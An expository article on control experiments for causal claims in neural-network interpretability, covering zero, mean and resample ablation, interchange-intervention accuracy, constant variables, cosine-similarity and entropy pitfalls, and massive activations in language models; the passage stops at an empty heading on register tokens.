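# Control experiments for causal interpretability claims: constant variables, summary statistics and other trivial explanations

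## What a causal claim about a network's internals says, and how it can be trivially explained

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a word, through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from earlier ones. Training sets the rules for computing these numbers, but nobody labels what they represent. Interpretability research tries to work out what these intermediate numbers represent and what they do. Many papers in the field claim that a certain part of the network encodes a property of the input and that the network uses that part to produce its output. Other papers deny such a claim. In both cases, the evidence can have a trivial explanation. For instance, the part may hold the same numbers for every input, or later layers may use only the average of its numbers. Control experiments are additional measurements that distinguish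 such trivial explanations from the interesting one.

Suppose an image model receives a photograph of a dog and answers "left" or "right" depending on which half of the picture the dog is in. Researchers study layer 12 and conclude that it stores the dog's position. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about real models in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*. They argue that models which answer questions about pictures attach an object's location to the internal vector for the object's name, and that this location influences the answer in a band of middle layers.

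### The chain from input to output

If X is the input, Z the part of the network under study and Y the output, the claim about layer 12 describes a chain, X → Z → Y. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, put a claim about visual reasoning models into this form and tested separately whether Z changes with X and whether Y changes with Z. The dog model also needs two experiments, because evidence for one link is not evidence for the other. One experiment moves the dog across the picture and records layer 12. The other leaves the picture alone, overwrites layer 12 and records the answer.

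Z is an *internal variable*, any measurable quantity inside a network that someone makes a claim about. It can be a single neuron, a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons) or the vector for one token (one of the units into which a model splits its input). In the dog example, Z is a feature map, a grid with one list of numbers for each patch of the picture. A *readout* is anything that takes Z as input, such as the network's own later layers or a separate classifier that a researcher trains on Z.

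The chain is rarely the only route from X to Y. Most modern networks have skip connections, which carry earlier results past a layer, so the later layers can often get at the picture without Z. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the standard way to divide the traffic, which comes from the statistics of mediation. Let Y be a score for how strongly the model favours "right" over "left". Write Z(x) for the feature map that picture x produces, and Y(x, z) for the score when the picture is x and someone forces the feature map to be z. If x shows the dog on the left and x′ is the same photograph mirrored, then

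$$\text{total effect} = Y(x', Z(x')) - Y(x, Z(x))$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x, Z(x))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(x', Z(x)) - Y(x, Z(x))$$

The total effect is the change in the score from mirroring the picture. The indirect effect is the change from keeping the original picture but replacing its feature map, Z, with the one from the mirrored picture. The direct effect is the change from mirroring the picture but keeping the original Z. If the indirect effect equals the total effect, Z can carry the whole effect of mirroring on the score. The claim that layer 12 stores the dog's position for the network's use implies a large indirect effect.

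### Reading an internal variable and overwriting it

The easiest evidence to get comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from an internal variable. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines a linear probe as ŷ = Wz + b. Researchers fit W and b on feature maps from pictures with known dog positions, and if the probe then gets new pictures right, position is decodable from layer 12. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes decodability as an association, which does not establish that the model represents the property at that layer, let alone what would happen if someone changed it. Philosophical accounts of representation also require more than decodability. Harding's 2023 criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require that the system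 use the information to perform the task.

To find out whether a network uses Z, researchers overwrite Z and check whether Y changes. Geiger and colleagues compare this to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer a brain region's function from the deficit that follows damage to it. Four kinds of replacement for Z are common in the literature.

*Zero ablation* sets every number in the feature map to zero. This is easy to do, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning, and later layers may respond to a grid of zeros as something bizarre rather than something empty. *Mean ablation* replaces the feature map with the average over many pictures. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses it on a model that reads diagrams because it keeps the layer's general statistics while removing what belongs to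 any one image. *Resample ablation* substitutes the feature map of another, randomly chosen picture. This is a real value of Z, with the dog wherever it was in that picture.

An *interchange intervention* also copies from a second picture, but the researcher chooses that picture and predicts the result. If the feature map from a photograph with the dog on the right is copied into the run on a photograph with the dog on the left, the answer should change to "right". This makes it a more precise test than an ablation, which according to Geiger and colleagues can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. However, the swap traces only what differs between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden. Swapping between them can locate the parts that distinguish the two people, but will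 miss any part that makes the answer a country.

Papers use the names of these interventions differently. Heimersheim and Nanda list "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" as other names for activation patching, while Geiger and colleagues use "activation patch" for any intervention on a hidden vector and "interchange intervention" only for one that inserts a value from a run on another input. It is safer to check which value was inserted, and where it came from, than to rely on the name.

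All four replacements can leave the network in an *off-distribution* state, one that it never produces on ordinary inputs. Zeros are the most obvious case, but values copied from real inputs can do so too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small geometric proof. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Take the first neuron's value from the rightmost point of the disc and the second neuron's value from the topmost point. The combination lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, although each value came from a real input. Sometimes this is harmless because the next layer's weights cancel the difference. But the off-distribution state can also activate a pathway that is inactive in normal operation, and the answer then flips as the hypothesis predicted, but through a mechanism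 the network doesn't normally use.

### Six trivial explanations

Suppose now that somebody has run these experiments on layer 12 and has a result, positive or negative. What else could have produced it?

First, Z may be a *constant variable*, meaning that its value is the same, or nearly the same, for every input tested. An interchange intervention then replaces Z's value with essentially the same value, so the answer doesn't change, however the later layers use Z. For example, Li and colleagues found that the vectors some models generate in place of words while working towards an answer are almost the same across different images and tasks.

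Z can also vary with the property, even perfectly, while the later layers make no use of it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers i, j and k and outputs their sum. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds i + j + k. The output weights are 0 for the first two units and 1 for the third, so the unit that holds i + j has no effect on the output. A probe would still read i + j without error, which could wrongly suggest that the network first adds i and j and then adds k. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes similar evidence from larger models, using "amnesic probing", which removes the information a probe has found and measures how much performance suffers. In that work, a probe's accuracy need not track how much the task depends on that information.

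A readout may depend on Z only through a *summary statistic*, a quantity such as a mean over positions that keeps part of the information and discards the arrangement. The later layers could locate the dog by which cell of the feature map's grid responds, or they could use only the average over the whole grid. The average would be enough if layer 12 had already encoded "dog on the left" in every cell, or if the left-hand dogs in the test set happened to stand on brighter grass. A *spatially averaged control* replaces every cell with that picture's average over all cells, which removes the layout and keeps the mean. If the answers stay the same, the readout did not need the layout.

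An intervention can also raise a model's score by countering its default answer. A model that answers "left" whenever it is in doubt will do badly on a test set full of pictures with the dog on the right, and any intervention that nudges it towards "right" will raise its score without using the picture. The *constant-input control* catches this by repeating the measurement with the same uninformative input every time, such as a blank image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), an intervention that seemed to help a vision-language model use its hidden knowledge of vertical position raised the score just as much when the picture was plain grey.

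The size of an intervention alone can also explain its effect. Overwriting layer 12 perturbs the network, and perhaps any perturbation of that size in that place would have changed the answer. Kang and colleagues measured this for their location vectors. Adding the vectors that should reverse the model's answer did so in a median of 64.6% of cases, while adding random noise of the same length did so in 29.5%. The gap is good evidence for their claim. But a flip rate of 30%, reported without the noise control, would have looked like evidence for the claim even though random noise produces about the same rate.

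The remaining possibility is that the method of analysis would return the same pattern for any network. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found statistically significant brain activity using what was then the standard analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases for neural networks, in which probes, maps of which pixels mattered, and even causal methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The salmon's brain activity disappears after correcting for the number of tests. Some of the network cases are harder, because the effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. A layer with random weights still passes on much of the picture, so a probe may well find the dog there. For a claim about what training put into layer 12,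 the relevant baseline is therefore the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, rather than chance.

### No information, no use, no need

"Z carries no input information", "Z is not used" and "Z is not needed" are separate negative claims, and any of them can be false while another is true. They sound like stronger and weaker versions of one finding, and papers conflate them.

The claim "Z carries no input information" concerns only the link from X to Z. In a network without randomness, it means that Z is constant over the tested inputs. If every tested photograph has the dog in the same spot, a variable that encodes the dog's position will look constant, even though it would change if the dog were elsewhere. The weaker claim that Z carries no information about position can be true even if Z changes with the colour of the dog's fur.

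"Z is not used" is a claim about the link from Z to Y. It means that the output would be the same for any of Z's values, as with the partial sum in the small adding network.

"Z is not needed" means that the network still gets the answer right without Z. This can be true even when the network uses Z, because another component may do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an OR gate, where either A or B is enough to produce the output, so corrupting only one of them changes nothing. They also describe backup components in language models, which contribute little until an ablation disables the usual one. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) makes the same point about models that still have access to the original image. An internal state may contain a lot of information, and may even improve the prediction, but still be unnecessary because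 the model can also reach the answer through the image.

A network can also depend on a variable that never changes. Suppose the dog model's later layers compare the dog's horizontal position s, which runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, with a threshold c, and answer "right" if s is larger than c. The threshold is stored in a neuron whose value is 0.5 for every picture, so the neuron carries no information about any of them. If it is set to zero, the model answers "right" for practically every dog. Mean ablation and interchange interventions both replace 0.5 with 0.5, so they leave the answers unchanged. These results are consistent because the network depends on the neuron's value, which does not depend on the picture. Large language models contain real examples called "massive activations", a few enormous values that hardly vary with the input but whose removal severely degrades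 the output.

### What a control does

A control experiment is a set of conditions that a researcher adds because they can predict something about the results from existing knowledge. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) uses the example of coffee and blood pressure. To find the effect of caffeine, a researcher can compare people who drink coffee with people who drink decaffeinated coffee. Water would be a worse comparison because other compounds in coffee could also cause a difference. If nobody's blood pressure changes, the equipment may be at fault, so the researcher can also give some participants a drug known to raise blood pressure.

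The decaffeinated coffee corresponds to a *matched null*, a comparison that copies the procedure and size of an experiment and removes only the property under test. (The more common term "negative control" is best avoided because Hunter and colleagues find it applied to groups that receive no treatment, groups that receive the usual treatment, and separate populations that should not respond.) Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built a matched null for mean ablation in image models. They took the change that the ablation makes to the network's internal state, shuffled its channels, and added the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change has the same length and is added at the same place, but it no longer bears any relation to what the missing block had computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled version,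 the extra damage comes from losing the block's content.

The blood-pressure drug is a *positive control*, a case where an effect is known to exist, which shows that the experiment could have detected one. Kousar and Zia needed a positive control as well as a matched null, which guards against believing in an effect that is not there. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled disturbances did almost equal damage on average, possibly only because the comparison was too insensitive to detect the effect of content. So they ran it on two other image models, where the real ablation of a block reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 percentage points more than its null did.

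A claim that a component has no causal role needs controls at least as much as a claim that it has one. If the dog model already performs at chance, ablating layer 12 can't make it noticeably worse, so the layer will seem to have no effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), an audit of single-component ablations in the small language model GPT-2, concludes that neither a positive nor a null result is sufficient on its own. It calls for a check that the code removes what it should, a performance measure with room to change, and matched controls on data not used to choose the component.

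## What each test returns when the variable is constant

A readout simple enough to solve by hand shows how zero, mean and resample ablation respond to a constant variable. Suppose Z is a single number, and the readout multiplies it by a gain g and adds a contribution c from the rest of the network, so that Y = gZ + c. Over the tested inputs, Z has mean m and standard deviation s. Replacing Z with another number z′ changes the output by g(z′ − Z), since c is the same before and after. Some of these changes are positive and some negative, so they need squaring before averaging over the inputs. The expected squared changes are

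$$\text{zero ablation: } E[(0 - gZ)^2] = g^2(m^2 + s^2)$$

$$\text{mean ablation: } E[(gm - gZ)^2] = g^2 s^2$$

$$\text{resample ablation: } E[(gZ' - gZ)^2] = 2g^2 s^2$$

The first line holds because the average of Z² is the squared mean of Z plus its variance. In the third line, Z′ is the value on another input drawn at random. Z′ has the same variance as Z and is independent of it, so the two variances add.

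Let g = 3 and m = 5. If Z is constant, then s = 0 and the three ablations return 225, 0 and 0. If Z varies with s = 1, they return 234, 9 and 18. Zero ablation barely separates the two cases, because 225 of the 234 come from moving Z from its mean to zero and only 9 from variation between inputs. Someone who ran only zero ablation on a constant Z would find a large effect and might conclude that the network relies on information Z encodes about the picture, although a constant Z encodes none.

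The 225 also depends on an arbitrary choice of origin. If we subtract 5 from Z on every input and add 15 to c, the network's outputs stay the same, but zero ablation now returns 0 for the constant variable and 9 for the varying one. Mean and resample ablation return the same numbers as before.

### Constant or ignored?

If the readout ignores Z, then g = 0 and all three formulas give 0, whatever m and s are. A null result from a swap can therefore mean either that the network ignores Z or that it depends on Z but always receives the same value.

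Under the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, one variable directly depends on another if changing the second from one value to another, with everything else held fixed, changes the first. The definition allows any two values, but a swap can only use values that occur in the test set. A constant variable has only one value there, so a swap can't show whether anything depends on it.

Measuring how much Z varies resolves the ambiguity. If s is clearly above zero and resample ablation still returns 0, the linear readout must have g = 0. If s is zero, the swap gives no information about g. Zero ablation separates the two networks in this example (225 against 0), but it does so by setting Z to a value it never takes. It would also return 0 for a constant variable whose value was zero.

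Mean ablation can mislead when the readout is nonlinear. Suppose Z is +1 when the dog is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, equally often, and the readout squares Z, perhaps to detect whether a dog is present anywhere. The output is 1 for every picture, and swapping Z between pictures doesn't change it. But the mean of Z is 0, so mean ablation changes the output to 0 on every picture. This effect shows that the output depends on Z being away from zero, not that the readout uses the dog's position.

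For any readout f(Z) that simply adds to the rest of the network's output, the two ablations come apart as follows:

$$\text{mean ablation} = \operatorname{Var}[f(Z)] + \big(E[f(Z)] - f(m)\big)^2$$

$$\text{resample ablation} = 2\operatorname{Var}[f(Z)]$$

The last term of the first line is zero for a linear readout, and it is the whole effect in the squaring example. This gives an easy check on real data. If the squared effect of resampling is far from twice that of mean ablation, the readout is probably not linear over the range of Z, and it may respond unusually to the mean.

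| Variable and readout | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 5, gain 3 | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 1, gain 3 | 234 | 9 | 18 |
| Any variable, gain 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1, readout squares it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Measures of variation

The variation in Z can be measured by running the network on many inputs, recording Z and computing its standard deviation, s. It is harder to say how small s must be to call Z constant. A small s is not enough, because a variable with s = 0.001 and a gain of 3,000 produces the same mean and resample effects as one with s = 1 and a gain of 3.

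Dividing the standard deviation by the mean is a common way to remove the units. In the example this gives 0.2. If the origin shifts by 5 again, the mean becomes zero and the ratio is undefined, although the network does the same thing. In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) rejected this ratio because many networks keep the mean of their activations at zero by design.

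For vectors, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors for two inputs. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A high average seems to say that the vectors are nearly the same, but a single large shared component is enough to produce it. Suppose every vector is the sum of a common part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity of any two inputs is then

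$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99$$

Even when a large shared component makes cosine similarity high, the vectors' individual parts could still identify every input perfectly. A readout that ignores the shared direction would receive only those individual parts. Subtracting the average vector first brings the similarity down to about zero. Any claim based on cosine similarity that a model's latent reasoning tokens are the same for all images needs this correction. Cosine similarity can also mislead because it does not measure length, so two vectors of very different lengths have a similarity of 1 if they point the same way.

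*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment of its own that a shared component distorted. The experiment changed the internal state of one language model, translated the change into the state of a second model, and correlated the resulting shifts in their outputs. A meaningless control based on random tokens scored 0.70, while the genuine pair of models scored 0.39. The intervention had overwritten every position with the same averaged vector, which pushed both models towards the same frequent words, and this shared shift dominated the correlation. Subtracting the average shift removed the problem. A gentler intervention at a single position also removed it, and even without the subtraction, the highest-scoring control then reached only 0.23, while the lowest-scoring genuine pair reached 0.67.

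Mutual information measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about the input. It is zero when Z is exactly constant, and it doesn't depend on Z's origin or units. Because it ignores scale, it can be high even when Z barely varies. If 1,000 pictures give 1,000 different values of Z, an exact calculation returns log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even if the values differ only in the ninth decimal place and no later layer responds to differences that small.

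Estimates from data have the opposite problem, since they are rarely exactly zero. In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) applied an estimator of entropy (how unpredictable a variable is) 5,000 times to control variables without information, made from a constant with tiny numerical jitter or from weak random noise. It returned 0.0005 nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and 95% of the results were below 0.0007. An estimate is evidence of variation only if it exceeds a floor like this one, measured with the same sample size and settings.

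#### Active units in autoencoders

Researchers have the most practice at detecting constant variables in variational autoencoders. These networks compress an input into a few latent variables and then reconstruct it from them. The encoder gives each latent a mean and a variance for every input, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Training often leaves some latents *collapsed*, with practically the same distribution for every input. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced the standard way to count the others. They compute the variance of the latent's mean across inputs,

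$$A_u = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(E[u \mid x]\big)$$

and call the latent u an *active unit* if A is above 0.01.

The threshold works well where collapsed and active latents form two separate groups, though it looks arbitrary. Burda and colleagues saw two widely separated groups in their own models, and removing the inactive latents changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats. Clapham and colleagues compared the rule with an entropy threshold that they calibrated for each model. Across 180 trained models of four architectures, the two methods classified fewer than 1% of latents differently.

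Without such a gap, the count depends heavily on the threshold. *All-Atom GPCR-Ligand Dynamics Simulation via a Residual Latent Flow Mode* (2026) reports active units for an autoencoder that models the movement of a receptor protein and the molecule bound to it. At the usual threshold, 92.2% of the latents are active. But each latent is tied to one coordinate of an atom, so it would vary even if it only copied that coordinate. After subtracting the coordinate, 80.6% are still active at the usual threshold, but only 36.0% are at a threshold of 0.05.

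Clapham and colleagues also worked out how the active-units statistic, which is s² as in mean ablation, relates to two others. The first is the part of the training penalty that depends on the latent's mean μ. It is proportional to the average of μ², which is m² + s² as in zero ablation, so a latent stuck at 5 would score high on it. (Training makes this rare by pushing the means of unused latents towards zero.) The second is the entropy of μ. A small variance always implies a low entropy, but entropy can also be low when the variance is large. Their counterexample is a variable whose distribution has two narrow spikes at +a and −a, much like the one that recorded which side the dog was on. Its variance is large, but its entropy, as defined for continuous variables, falls without limit as the spikes get narrower. A rule based on entropy alone could therefore class a perfect record of left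 and right as collapsed.

A statistic computed only from the encoder's mean can also miss information in the latent. *RST* (2026), a paper on certifying that a latent carries information, points out that the encoder's mean and variance are separate statistics of the same latent. Full collapse requires both to be independent of the input. A latent with a constant mean could still pass information to the decoder if its variance changes with the input.

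Clapham and colleagues rescaled collapsed latents to correct for their small size and found that classifiers could still read the class label and other properties of the input from them. The effect was strongest in identifiable autoencoders, a variant that receives extra information such as the class label during training. Classifiers could read the label from nearly every collapsed latent in these models, but performed at chance on the collapsed latents of an ordinary autoencoder of matched capacity. Because "collapsed" describes only how little a variable varies, showing that the variable carries no information about a property also requires a probe on its rescaled values.

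Averaging a feature map over positions before measuring its variance can also make a varying map look constant. For example, if a map has one bright cell that is always at the dog's position, every cell varies from picture to picture but the average stays the same. Quiroga and colleagues avoid this by computing the variance in each cell first and then averaging the variances.

### Scores that a constant variable passes

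Some tests give a variable a higher score the less it changes, so a constant variable scores perfectly. For example, a neuron that detects dogs is more useful if it responds to a dog at any angle, and the natural measure of this invariance is how little the neuron's value changes when the picture rotates. A dead neuron gets a perfect score on this measure because its value never changes.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, built a guard against this into their measure. They give each neuron its own threshold, set so that the neuron "fires" on 1% of random inputs. They then find the inputs that activate it most strongly, transform them slightly, for example by rotating them, and count how often the neuron still fires. The score is

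$$S = \frac{\text{firing rate on transformed versions of its best inputs}}{\text{firing rate on random inputs}}$$

A neuron that always fires on the transformed inputs but on only 1% of random ones scores 100. No threshold makes a constant neuron fire on 1% of random inputs, because it fires either always or never. For neurons that keep repeating one value, Goodfellow and colleagues accept a rate above 1%. Under this rule, a completely constant neuron fires on every input and scores 1/1 = 1. Among the single-layer networks they tested, the one without regularisation averaged about 26 and the best one about 32.

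Quiroga and colleagues object that nothing justifies the figure of 1%, and that firing thresholds suit biological neurons better than modern networks. Their score instead divides the variance of an activation across transformed versions of the same picture by its variance across different pictures under the same transformation. A score of zero means perfect invariance. A constant neuron gives 0/0, which they set to 1, the same score as a neuron that varies as much with the transformation as with the choice of picture. They call this a compromise. It keeps constant neurons from being counted as invariant, but a reader who sees a score of 1 can't tell which kind of neuron produced it without looking at the two variances.

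Sometimes only the second variance is zero. If every picture in a dataset has a black border, neurons that take input only from the border are constant until a rotation or shift moves something else into that area. Quiroga and colleagues give these neurons an infinite score. The neurons were constant only on the original pictures, which is a reason to state which inputs a claim of constancy covers.

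#### Predicting its own future

Constant variables also do well on tests of self-prediction. When physicists describe a complicated system with a few variables, a standard requirement is *closure*, which means that those variables predict their own future without help from the full state. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applied this test to a description that maps every state of the system to zero, so a prediction of zero is always right.

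The experiment used a public collection of chaotic systems, 129 of which suited the method. The empty description passed the closure test on 124 of them, with an error of exactly zero. It failed on the other five only because the code evaluated each system's original equations at the point zero, where the equations for those five are undefined. Without this step, the empty description passes on all 129. An objective that rewards simplicity as well as self-prediction favors the empty description even more, because no description is simpler than a constant.

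The remedy was a second test, which asks whether the description preserves quantities chosen in advance. In simplified form, for an observable P and its reconstruction P̂ from the reduced description, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\sum (\hat{P} - P)^2}{\sum (P - \bar{P})^2}$$

where P̄ is the average of P over the states. A description that keeps everything scores 1. A constant description yields the same P̂ for every state. The best single guess is the average, which makes the fraction equal to 1 and the score 0, so a constant can never score above 0. The test required more than 0.5 and rejected the empty description on all 129 systems.

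On these 129 systems, the combined tests rejected the serious candidate every time as well as the empty description, so these results don't show that the tests can tell the two apart. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* attributes the serious candidate's failure to the paper's method of proposing candidates, which can only find flat reductions in systems that need curved ones. The evidence that the tests can accept anything comes from 24 artificial systems with a known correct reduction. The combined tests accepted all 24 correct reductions and none of 72 empty or wrong ones, while closure alone accepted 47 of those 72. One of the wrong candidates kept only the fast-changing part of the system, which soon decays to zero and then predicts itself as well as a constant does.

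The same trap exists inside a neural network. If layer 12 of a video model predicts its own next state very well, it may have learned how dogs move, or it may hold the same numbers in every frame. (Another of the paper's experiments uses matched controls to test the features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models.)

#### Interchange accuracy

Swapping a constant variable does nothing, but it can still score 50% on *interchange intervention accuracy*, the standard measure for interchange interventions. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines this measure as the share of input pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the hypothesis's prediction.

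One hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the last digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1. If a swap replaces it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. If the carry comes from 38 + 47, it is 1 again and the model should still answer 42, so an intervention that does nothing also gives the right answer.

With randomly chosen second inputs, the predicted answer changes in about half of the pairs, according to Mueller and colleagues. An intervention without any effect therefore scores about 50%, provided the model answers the original questions correctly, which the benchmark ensures by discarding the ones it gets wrong. More generally, if a share r of the pairs should change and the intervention succeeds on a share a of those while leaving the rest alone, then

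$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - r) + ra$$

With r = 0.5, an accuracy of 75% means success on only half of the pairs where something was supposed to happen.

Mueller and colleagues mixed the random pairs in equal parts with pairs that always require a different answer. On this mixture, an intervention with no effect should score about 25%. Gemma-2, one of the two models they tested on addition, averaged 30% to 33% across its layers, depending on the method, and they describe this as chance. With random pairs alone, a similarly unsuccessful intervention would have scored near 50%, which might have looked like partial support for the carrying hypothesis.

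Only pairs whose answer should change test whether the variable does anything, but pairs whose answer should stay the same are useful for catching interventions that change too much. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the aim is to change the country that a model associates with a city without changing the continent or the language. Half of the questions ask about the attribute being changed and half about something else. Swapping the entire internal vector averaged between 46% and 52% on this task, about the same as doing nothing would. Changing everything and changing nothing therefore give similar overall accuracy, but they can be distinguished by reporting accuracy separately for each half.

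The same name can also refer to a measure that gives the highest score when an intervention changes nothing. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of components that is enough for a task. The test replaces the values of all components outside that set with their values from a second input, then counts how often the model still ranks the original answer above the second input's answer. Leaving a constant component out of the set doesn't lower the score, because the swap doesn't change its value. The set can therefore look complete even when the network depends on a constant outside it.

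### A constant input in attribution

Attribution methods assign each input or internal component a share of responsibility for an output. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) tested eight of these methods on a small network that had learned a function of four inputs, each +1 or −1. Counting how often flipping an input changes the function's output gives that input's correct importance. They then trained a network with a fifth input that was always 1. This input has no mutual information with the output, but every method ranked it as important, often as the most important.

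Reing and colleagues measured the error as the distance between the assigned and the correct importances, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Without the constant input, the eight methods had errors between 0.03 and 0.11. With it, the error was 0.17 for saliency, which uses only the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with the input), and between 0.34 and 0.48 for the other seven. Reing and colleagues' own method had an error of 0, but it filters out constant variables by design.

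The attribution methods may have described the network accurately, even if their scores differ from the correct importances, which come from the function the network was meant to learn. The fifth input was always 1 during training, so nothing stopped the network from using it as a fixed offset, like the threshold neuron in the dog model. If it did, setting that input to 0 or −1 would change the output. It would still be a mistake to use the scores to identify which inputs explain the differences between outputs.

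The linear readout from the start of the section shows where the score comes from. The gradient of Y with respect to Z is g = 3, whether Z varies or not. Multiplying the gradient by the value of Z, as some methods do, gives 3 × 5 = 15, whose square is the 225 from zero ablation. Arora and colleagues use versions of these methods that multiply the gradient by the difference between Z on the original input and Z on a second one,

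$$\text{score} = \big(Z(x) - Z(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial Z}$$

For a constant variable, the difference is zero, so this version, like a swap, gives a score of zero even if the network depends on the constant.

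## Replacing an internal variable by zero, by its mean or by another input's value

On a real network nobody knows the gain or the shape of the readout, so researchers have to run the replacements and work backwards from the results. For layer 12 of the dog model, the comparison goes like this:

1. Choose the reference inputs, for example 1,000 photographs of dogs that are not in the test set.
2. Run the network on them and average the feature map separately for each position and each channel. (In a language model, one token's value can be thousands of times larger than the next one's, so a single average over all positions would suit neither.)
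3. Run the network on the test photographs, overwrite layer 12 with the average, let the later layers compute as usual, and record the accuracy.
4. Repeat step 3 with zeros, and again with the feature map of a randomly drawn reference photograph.
5. Measure how much the feature map varies between photographs, because a null result from a swap means little without this.

The pattern of harm then suggests what kind of variable it is.

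| Zero | Mean | Resample | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | None | None | The network needs the usual value but not the differences between inputs |
| Harm | Harm | Harm | The network uses what the variable encodes about the input, or any replacement disrupts it |
| None | None | None | The network does not need the variable |
| Harm | Harm | None | The mean is itself an unusual value, as with the squaring readout |
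| None | None | Harm | Another input's value misleads the network, while zero and the mean are neutral |

In the top row, the variable may be constant, or it may vary in ways that don't affect this task. The measurement in step 5 distinguishes these two cases.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found internal values that a network needs and that stay nearly constant across inputs. They call a value massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values that a layer holds for a short sentence are massive. They always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Over 100 texts, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard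 deviation of 141. A value of median size varied far more relative to its mean, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. They measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) and average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks.

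| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

These perplexities are for Wikipedia text, and two other text collections showed the same pattern. Setting four numbers to zero ruined the smaller model's predictions, while replacing those numbers with their averages had almost no effect.

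As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized values, and performance did not drop. This rules out the possibility that zeroing any four values breaks the model, but the size of the change could still matter, because the control moved each value by about 0.2 and the main experiment moved the largest one by about 2,557. The mean replacement is more informative about size because it typically moved the largest value by around 141, hundreds of times further than the control did, and still caused no harm.

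Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses its massive activations, a few huge constants, as a bias, meaning a fixed number added regardless of the input. In the layers after these constants appear, most attention goes to the tokens that hold them, and these tokens make nearly the same contribution at every position in the text. To test this explanation, they trained a version of GPT-2 with explicit bias terms in its attention layers. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations. This is good supporting evidence because it doesn't depend on overwriting anything in a trained model.

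Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the replacements on many more models. They also ran the experiments with the special beginning-of-text token, which most models receive in normal use but the earlier experiments omitted by default. Some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text show how much the models differ.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
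|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean was harmless or nearly harmless in every model that had them, which supports the finding that these values work as constants. But zeroing them barely affects Phi-4 and Falcon-2-11B, which contradicts the finding that models need them. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Zeroing tended to do more damage where the values rise sharply in the first few layers, stay flat and then fall sharply at the end, but there were exceptions.

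### What do register tokens store?

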